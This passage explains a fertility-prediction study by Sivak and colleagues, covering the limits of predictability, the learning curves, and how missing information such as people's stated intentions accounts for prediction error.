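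This ceiling does not measure the Bayes error for the inputs that the contestants had. It is too high insofar as the simulation assumes that everyone knows their intentions, never changes them and acts on them, and ignores chance in health, work and relationships. Two other choices make it too low. The simulation treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as random, although medical tests might predict some of them, and it counts a birth as predicted when its probability exceeds 0.5, which is not quite the threshold that maximises F1. Sivak and colleagues expect the upward errors to be larger, so they think they have understated the role of chance.

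The learning curves are consistent with excess error that more data barely reduces. The best register model gained little beyond about 100,000 training cases, and the survey model gained little beyond about 1,000. Very different methods, including a fine-tuned language model, reached similar scores, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. These results make it less likely that the main cause is a shortage of cases or a poor choice of algorithm, but they cannot rule out a pattern that every team missed.

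Missing information is a more plausible explanation. When Sivak and colleagues removed people's stated intentions from the survey data and retrained two models, both did much worse. When they gave the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra input, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people who had both survey and register data. After further tests, they attributed the gain partly to the additional variables and partly to the patterns the register model had learned from its much larger sample.
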